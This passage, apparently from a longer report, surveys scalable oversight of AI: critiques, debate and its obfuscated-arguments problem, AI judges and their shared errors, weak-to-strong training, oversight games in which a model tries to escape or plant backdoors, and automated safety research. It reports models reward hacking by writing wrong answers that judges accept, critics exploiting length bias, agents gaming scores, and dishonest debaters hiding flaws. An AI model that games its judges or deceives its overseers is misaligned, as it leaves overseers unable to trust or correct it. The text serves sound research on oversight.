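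OpenAI researchers tried decomposition on whole books in 2021. A model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. Labellers could judge each step from the text that went into it, without reading the whole book. Each judgement is quick, but it can miss what an earlier step left out. If the summary of pages 61 to 70 of a contract omits the price clause, every later summary can be faithful to its sources, and a manager who reads only the final summary still won't learn about the clause.

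### Pointing out flaws

A critique is a statement of an output's flaws, often written by an AI model. Suppose a labeller reads in a critique that the price clause on page seventy contradicts summary B. The labeller can check that page and reject the summary within a minute. If the critic finds no flaws, the labeller learns much less, because the critic may have missed one.

OpenAI researchers tested AI-written critiques with human evaluators, first on summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and then on code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critiques helped people find flaws, but the AI critics also invented some. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Critique will become more useful as models grow only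 if their skill as critics improves faster than their mistakes become harder to find.

Invented flaws do the most harm when real ones are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and a critic reports a real flaw in 80 of those and an invented one in 90 of the other 900. An overseer who takes a minute to check each report will catch 80 wrong summaries in just under three hours. If only 10 summaries are wrong, the same critic will report 8 real flaws and 99 invented ones. After dismissing a dozen false alarms in a row, an overseer may check the next report less carefully.

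### Debate

A critic's objection may be wrong, so the overseer may need help judging it, and then help judging the reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed continuing this exchange until it reaches a point that a person can judge. Two AI systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the systems on this zero-sum game by self-play, the method used to train the program AlphaZero to play Go.

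In one example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure about Bali, which sounds warmer, before hearing of the passport problem, and then sure about Alaska before hearing of the expedited service. The debate therefore continues until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. Because the systems follow a single line of argument, they never discuss Bali's beaches or the case for Hawaii, and the debate stays short even when a full account of the question would be enormous.

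The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Where the claim is true, both systems should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The developer needs debates only during training, since the trained system can answer questions directly afterwards. A reward model can replace the human judge in most debates.

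### A dispute over 512 pages

Suppose two AI systems have read 512 pages of a city's payment records. System A says the payments add up to $8,412,000, and system B says $8,372,000. The judge asks each for the total of each half. They both give $4,150,000 for pages 1 to 256, but for the remaining pages A says $4,262,000 and B says $4,222,000. The dispute must be about pages 257 to 512, so the judge asks them to split those in half, and so on. After nine rounds, a single page is left. A says it records payments of $52,000, and B says $12,000. The judge reads the page, finds $12,000, and declares B the winner.

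At two minutes a page, reading all the records would take about 17 hours. In the debate, the judge reads one page and checks 18 sums to confirm that each system's figures for the two halves add up to the figure it gave before. If each sum takes half a minute, the whole job takes 11 minutes. Doubling the records would add only one round, which takes a minute.

A system that tells the truth will always win this debate. If A's total is false, at least one of its two halves must also be false, because two correct halves would add up to the correct total. The same is true at every later split, so A eventually has to make a false claim about a single page. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to settle how many prime numbers there are up to a very large number, with a judge who can only add, subtract and, at the end, test whether one number is prime.

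But the judge has not checked B's total. If both totals are false, B can win by being right about the last page. Training should discourage this, because an opponent with the correct total would beat B. The judge also has to know that the page is genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### What the complexity result assumes

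Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out which questions debate could settle in principle. They replaced the human judge with a fast program, H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. On its own, H can solve problems in P, and if it checks one system's answer, it can settle problems in NP. When an opponent is allowed one reply, the system defending an answer can win if

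∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

The formula means that H accepts some statement x about question q no matter what objection y the opponent raises. Each further round adds another layer to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

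The theorem assumes optimal play, which could require far more computing power than any real system has. Irving and colleagues describe the comparison as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that the result assumes an AI that can already solve these problems, and argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning. Training may not produce the best debater, even if the judge can recognise one.

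The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose a person makes ten judgements in a debate and gets each one wrong 2 per cent of the time. If any mistake could decide the debate, they will reach the wrong verdict up to 18 per cent of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for mistakes with two error rates: how often a correctly performed check lets a false claim through, and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. Developers would have to measure both for each kind of work.

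### Claims that do not split

Halving works for the payment records because the total is the sum of the pages. Suppose the city paid the same invoice twice, on page 40 and on page 430. Repeated halving wouldn't find the error, because each page is accurate on its own and the error appears only when someone compares the two. System B could still win by naming both pages, and the judge would read two pages instead of one.

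The problem is harder if the systems disagree about whether the city paid too much for a bridge. They may agree on every payment and still disagree about how much a shorter journey is worth, or what the city should have bought instead. Debate can then show the judge where they disagree, but the judge still has to make the difficult decision.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. This gives them less incentive to outargue each other, but the method works only if the disagreement can be reduced to such points.

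### Flaws that neither side can find

The payment records are also an easy case because both systems can work out the total for any set of pages. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people played the debate game, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution for it.

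The standard example uses a number that is the product of two large primes. Both systems can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest system claims that the number is prime. To support this, it divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The test shows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one, so the honest system has to guess. If only one range contains a factor, it guesses correctly one time in ten. After three rounds of such splits, the chance that it has picked the right range every time is one in 1,000.

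One solution is to make the systems write out an argument in which a person could check every step, so that the honest system doesn't have to search for the flaw in a chain of ever smaller claims. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can check may be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. For a large change to a program, for example, the system would have to document how and why every piece of code works. Splitting an argument avoids writing it all out, but also lets a dishonest system hide the flaw.

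### Making the prover find the error

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then choose a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces the estimate. The prover earns more for finding a larger error, and loses if it gets the direction wrong.

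In the prime number example, suppose again that only one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator gives each range a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The prover can't find the range with the factor either, so it will probably pick one of the other nine, where the estimate was wrong by only 0.1. If it splits that range in the same way, the error in the next round is at most 0.01. A prover gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

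A truthful prover can win if it knows the correct answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. Flaws in any 2 of the 8 would remove the majority. If the 2 flawed studies are picked at random from the 8, each has a one in four chance of being flawed but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, because the steps could fail on different occasions and their probabilities of failure would then add up.

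Correct arguments that depend on many delicate steps can therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for safety, because an estimator can defeat a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable. A prover defending its code, for example, would have to supply enough tests that its case didn't depend on any one of them.

The theorem's margins can be very small. If the systems split a claim d times, a truthful prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1). For the total of the payment records, where both halves must be right at every split, ρ is 2 and d is 9, which gives 1/1,024. If ρ were 4, the guaranteed reward would be less than one millionth. The estimator's errors must be smaller than this margin, and the bound on the computing power it needs grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. The guarantee is therefore most useful for arguments that are stable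 and need few rounds.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of its definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found the error and corrected it in a July 2026 revision.

### Questioning a system from a saved state

Prover-estimator debate still needs an opponent that tries to win. If both systems support the same false answer, neither will challenge it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to question a single AI system without assuming that any system is truthful. An overseer who controls the computer can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The second answer can't depend on the first question, because the restored system has no trace of it.

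Suppose a system claims that more than half of the 512 pages record a late delivery, when only 162 do. To support its claim, it has to give false answers about at least 95 pages. A judge who reads 23 pages at random has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false answer. With so few pages, the system could write down all its answers before the judge chose which to check. With millions of answers and a long calculation that uses them, the judge couldn't read everything, and a dishonest system could adjust each reply to fit the questions so far unless the saved state was restored.

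This works only if the conclusion is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small share of the underlying answers changed. The total of the payments isn't robust, because one false page changes it, so the judge would have to read nearly all 512 pages. Debate can settle a dispute over the total in nine rounds, provided one system is truthful.

The system must also have no memory outside the saved state. An AI agent that could write to a file or send a message might leave itself a note about earlier questions, and the guarantee would fail. Many useful agents need to do both, so the overseer would have to block those actions or restore the files as well.

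Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on calculations that took a majority vote over up to 67 million partial views of a handwritten digit. The verifier typically checked only 74 to 80 of the votes. With 67 million views, the verifier took about an eighth as long as repeating the calculation, but the prover took about 60 times as long. The experiment shows that the protocol runs efficiently, but it used an image classifier in place of human judgement, so it doesn't show that people can use the protocol to supervise a language model.

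### The mixed record of early experiments

*AI safety via debate* included a simple experiment, also with handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that could see only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Two AI agents then argued for different digits and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, though they couldn't lie about what the pixels showed. This raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9 per cent.

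Experiments with written arguments had less consistent results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue about reading comprehension questions from QuALITY, and found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 when the debaters could see the text and the judge couldn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI models also helped judges who couldn't see the text. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year, and found small or no gains when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

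*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes that Parrish and colleagues' judges could read the story for a limited time, while later experiments hid it completely. A judge who can't see the text can learn a lot from two systems that quote it, so the later experiments show that debate can bring out hidden evidence. They provide less evidence that debate would help a manager who has all ninety pages of the contract but doesn't understand the indexation formula.

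How well debate appears to work also depends on what it is compared with. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system defends an answer to the judge with no opponent. Many of them assigned the consultant a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it would with a system that usually defends the answer it would have given on its own.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

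Elasky and colleagues used a fairer comparison in May 2026. An AI model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem and defended it to a weaker model acting as judge. In the debate version, another copy of the stronger model acted as critic and said whether it agreed with the solution. The judge could see everything and decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

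They scored the judge's verdicts using macro-F1. The F1 score for correct solutions is 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of accepted solutions that were correct and r is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted. They calculated a similar score for incorrect solutions and averaged the two to get macro-F1. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100, it is right 80 per cent of the time, but it scores 0.89 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

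The table shows how much higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. It also shows how often the judge had checked the solution for itself in a sample of cases it judged correctly.

| Debating model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
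| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs but did not measurably help the last two. Where it helped, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

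Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't gain from debate, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of checking it. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. With only five pairs, general differences in ability might also explain the pattern.

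The results complicate Leike's argument that evaluation is easier than generation. All the stronger models were better at checking solutions (76 to 91 per cent success) than at producing them (60 to 74 per cent), including in the two pairs where debate failed. The critic's advantage over the judge mattered more than the difference between checking and producing.

The later rounds of debate rarely changed the judges' verdicts. When judges saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, their verdicts matched those from the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time in the three successful pairs. A developer who wants a verdict on code could therefore save money by asking for one independent critique. On one of the successful pairs, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap.

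### Training with debate

A single critique may be less reliable once developers train systems to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They knew the right answers but didn't use them in the debate training. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

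The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the right answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak for many more training steps. This may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. In further tests, a weaker judge was easier to fool, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

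The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think a system trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. A 150-word limit may be enough to point out a mistake in algebra but too short to explain what is wrong with a research plan.

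### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading an exchange. In one pair, about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned them, and the false one was that it had funded research and then decided they weren't viable. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words.

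Among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged the same question alone, the share who were right rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen of them switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Among the 80 people who talked to a single AI consultant, the share who were right went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did among those who read a debate.

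This is encouraging, but 57.6 per cent isn't far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers had recruited about equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic. Among those with false beliefs, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, so most were still wrong after the debate. The final results for debate and consultancy differ by only 9 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Accuracy after the debate was higher, at 65.3 per cent, when the researchers combined judgements from groups of three and gave more weight to the more confident people.

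Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, which made more than 75,000 decisions. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When told to start from a true or false belief, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, but three other commercial models barely changed.

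Many of the AI judges probably knew the facts already, so they had little to gain from the debates. The results show that a debate that helps a person may do nothing for a model, or may mislead it. They are not evidence that people are better judges than AI models, because Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than the human judges even after reading the debates.

People can also be swayed by things other than evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* and found that persuasive techniques such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts towards whichever side used them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a judge can also reach the right verdict but come away with a slanted view of the evidence. For example, a system could win the dispute over the city's payments honestly while leaving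 the judge suspicious of an official who did nothing wrong.

### Questions without an answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers, and most of the questions were short, such as identifying a digit, choosing a statement, or deciding whether a program works. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could also find an unstated assumption in a scientific proposal or a contradiction between distant parts of a long document, but they didn't test this. Carro and colleagues caution that their questions were hard because people didn't know the subject, not because the reasoning was long.

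Researchers could use sandwiching to test debate on more open-ended work. Commercial lawyers could grade the results on a contract task, but experts on congestion pricing might disagree about the right answer.

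## Letting AI systems do the checking

Debate and critique can reduce the time a person spends on each output, but the person still has to read something every time. Developers save far more time when an AI model also gives the verdict. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) notes that AI judges already filter training data, choose between outputs and supply rewards for systems that handle images as well as text.

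In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, 1,000 human verdicts at three minutes each would take 50 hours and cost $1,500 to $3,000. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of AI judges in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 per 1,000 verdicts and typically answered in under two seconds. JEV, a specialised judge that returns a verdict and probabilities without explanation, cost about 4 cents per 1,000 and typically took 0.15 seconds.

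At these prices, a firm can afford to check everything. If 10 per cent of outputs are wrong and GPT-6 Astra, as the judge, accepts 40 per cent of the wrong ones, catching an error costs about 20 cents, compared with $167 at the $10 per check used earlier. Even with a judge that accepted 90 per cent of wrong outputs, catching an error would cost $1.20. The firm's main problem becomes the errors that its judge accepts, and it can't remove those by paying the same judge for more checks.

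### Judging by a written rubric

Developers usually give an AI judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric for summaries of the supply contract might require the judge to reject any that leave out a clause affecting the price. The judge reads the contract, the summary and the rubric, and returns a verdict or a score. A rubric for testing whether a model resists harmful requests might give 1 for a clear refusal, 5 to 7 for meaningful partial help, and 8 to 10 for concrete instructions.

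When an AI judge checks outputs, people write the criteria instead of reading the outputs, so they have to know in advance what could go wrong. If the criteria don't mention price clauses, the judge may approve a clear, accurate contract summary that omits the one on page seventy.

The judge may also apply the rubric badly. JEV was within about three points of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy when it could find the verdict directly in the text, for example by checking an answer against supplied evidence. It was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where it had to work out the verdict. It was also 13.5 points behind when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. Other researchers have found that AI judges of code can change their verdicts because of variable names or misleading comments.

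### Sending some cases to people

A firm can let an AI judge handle most cases and pay people to check the rest. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) works out how to divide the work when a firm wants to know how common a fault is. In its simulation, the firm has to decide whether 10 or 20 per cent of items are faulty, with at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong in either case. Each item costs 1 unit to obtain and 1 more to show to an AI judge, which is right 80 per cent of the time. People are always right but usually cost more than the AI judge.

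Their policy, SCALE, keeps a running total of the evidence and stops when the evidence is strong enough. For each item, it asks the AI judge, a person, or the AI judge first and then, depending on the judge's answer, possibly a person. When a human verdict cost 10 units, SCALE cost 1,093 units on average, compared with 1,718 for people alone and 2,021 for the AI judge alone.

Using the AI judge on its own is expensive because its mistakes shrink the difference the firm is trying to detect. The judge flags four-fifths of faulty items and a fifth of good ones, so it flags 26 per cent of all items when 10 per cent are faulty and 32 per cent when 20 per cent are faulty. The firm needs to check many more items to tell 26 per cent from 32 than to tell 10 per cent from 20.

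The savings from mixing human and AI verdicts disappeared when human verdicts were very cheap or very expensive. When each human verdict cost 2 units, SCALE cost 614 units in total and using people alone cost 613. When each cost 50 units, SCALE relied almost entirely on the AI judge and cost about the same as using the judge alone.

Escalation can also fail if the firm is wrong about the AI judge's error rates, which the main simulation assumes it knows exactly. Suppose the firm believes the judge wrongly flags 20 per cent of good items, but the true figure is 27 per cent. If 10 per cent of all items are faulty, the judge will flag about 32 per cent, and a firm that relied on the judge alone would conclude that 20 per cent were faulty. Ham and colleagues describe a version that estimates the error rates from a pilot sample labelled by both people and the AI judge. The pilot has to resemble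 the judge's later work, which is hard to guarantee when training keeps changing the model's outputs.

Another option is to use a cheap AI judge first and send uncertain cases to a better one. In a test on 1,610 comparisons, Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdicts when it was confident and sent the other 31 per cent to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41 per cent of the price. On two harder sets of questions, matching GPT-6 Astra's accuracy meant sending it 74 per cent of comparisons, which saved only a quarter of the price.

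As with the audits of patient records, selective review misses confident errors, which can be a large share of an AI judge's mistakes. GPT-6 Astra was at least 90 per cent confident in 25 to 41 per cent of the comparisons it got wrong, depending on the benchmark. On long prose with no reference text, every AI judge tested performed close to chance but was still confident.

### When judges make the same mistakes

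A firm could ask a second AI judge to check the first one's work. Suppose each judge misses 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, they will both miss only 1 per cent, or 10 errors in 1,000. If their misses coincide, they will both miss the same 100 errors, and the second judge adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

0.1² + φ × 0.1 × 0.9

where φ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

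Kohli (2026) measured this correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the answer that 100 people chose most often counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, two judges that each missed 10 per cent of errors would both miss about 45 in 1,000, instead of the 10 that the firm might expect. The second judge would still catch more than half of the errors the first missed.

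Larger panels add very little. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which gives 2.2 for nine judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member and about 94 per cent predicted for independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such failure. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks.

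Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The pattern was similar on two other sets of sentences and in a test of choosing the better of two answers.

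Studies of many more models also found shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while random picks would have matched 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

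This similarity also biases AI judges. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored only 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

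Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. If this continues, AI judges will become less useful as checks on one another even as each one improves. Both 2025 studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so they don't show how similar today's best models are when they judge a research plan or a large program.

### A weak model supervising a stronger one

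Kim and colleagues found that AI judges also tended to underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that has the wrong answer to a question marks the right one as a mistake. A developer who trained a strong model on a weak model's answers might therefore expect the strong model to become no better than the weak one.

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They found that the larger model could outperform the small one, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They attributed this to the larger model already having much of the relevant knowledge, which the labels helped to bring out.

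Goel and colleagues repeated this experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The strong model beat its teacher by 3.3 points. Learning from correct labels would have raised that to 7.1 points, so it recovered 46 per cent of the performance gap. Training helped most when the teacher and the strong model started with different mistakes, which is another reason to worry if models are becoming more alike.

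AI agents later closed most of this gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents propose and test better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Anthropic reports that nine agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap on a set of chat data after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

Researchers need the correct labels to calculate that figure. A developer whose model outperformed every available expert wouldn't have them, and so couldn't tell whether a method had recovered 97 per cent of the gap or 7 per cent. The strong models in these experiments also had no apparent reason to resist, and a model that was trying to mislead its teacher would be much harder to supervise.

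### How the odds fall as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied that harder case by making supervision a contest. One model, the Guard, tries to catch the other, the Houdini, which tries to escape or deceive it. The researchers paired models of different abilities in four games and gave each model separate Elo ratings as Guard and as Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

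1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

They then estimated how ratings in each game rose with a model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. With a gap of 400 Elo points, people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about 91 per cent of the time. The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight across that gap.

| Game | The Guard's task | Chance of success |
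|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. Success generally fell further as the gap grew, although debate stayed near 50 per cent.

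These estimates allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Each smaller step is more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, the target is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. A single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Two steps succeed 50 per cent of the time each, or 25 per cent together. Four steps raise the overall chance to 33 per cent, but eight lower it to 27 per cent.

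The games also differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more likely to fool them. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor, though these backdoors were no harder to detect. A developer may therefore be able to improve the odds that oversight succeeds by choosing tasks in which ability helps the overseer more.

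Engels and colleagues ran only single-step games and calculated the results for several steps from fitted lines. They also told the models to deceive, and used simple games and models from early 2025. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for a real laboratory, but they show that a series of supervisors can fail often even when each step looks manageable.

### Research with and without a score

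Two studies from August 2026 tested whether AI could take over some AI safety research. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Claude agents tried to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them for about half an hour at a time and saw their scores on public benchmarks. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

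The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The 28 human researchers had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers tried to correct. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

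The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers couldn't see their scores and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The winning methods also made all ten models somewhat worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but they passed the check for lost abilities because the test was too small to rule out chance.

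Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to look for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The true rate may be higher, because the same Claude model powered the agents and reviewed the suspected cases, and it may miss the same things they do. The monitor also read the agents' written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that such reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what AI models are doing.

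The other study, Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), tested whether models could judge research proposals, which have no benchmark score to improve. Experienced safety researchers rated proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. In the final test, models had to predict which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researchers had rated higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher.

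With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, which makes it hard to rank the models or to distinguish even a score of 60 per cent from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure should also be read with care. Researchers agreed with one another 53 per cent of the time before discussing the proposals, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 77 per cent only after discussion, and only after Baig and colleagues had limited the comparison to pairs with confident ratings and a clear difference in score. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so the experts could have been wrong even where they agreed.

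The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with the feedback the models had than with how clever they are. The agents could try 1,601 methods because a program scored each one. A researcher choosing between two proposals may wait years to find out which was better, and may never learn what the rejected one would have achieved.

AI agents could therefore speed up safety research considerably while doing little to answer its hardest questions. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark because nobody has noticed them yet, or because they seem too minor in today's models to be worth measuring. Other faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. A laboratory that relied on these agents would make most of its progress on faults it could already measure, much as Christiano expected measurable goals to crowd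 out others in the wider economy.

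## Whether developers have reason to pay for better oversight

AI judges and critics make checking cheaper, but a firm gains from catching an error only if that error would have cost it something. In the earlier example, one in ten of a firm's AI outputs is wrong and a check catches 60 per cent of errors, so each check saves the firm $6 on average. At $10 per check, the firm does better by not checking. If the price falls to $5, it will check everything, which will also benefit the other people who bear most of the losses.

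Cheaper oversight doesn't give a company a reason to correct errors it profits from. Suppose a flattering answer brings a user back to a chatbot, which earns the company 3 cents from advertising. A check that replaced it with an honest answer would lose the company that money even if the check were free. Cheaper oversight will therefore help most where companies already lose money from bad answers.

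### The alignment tax

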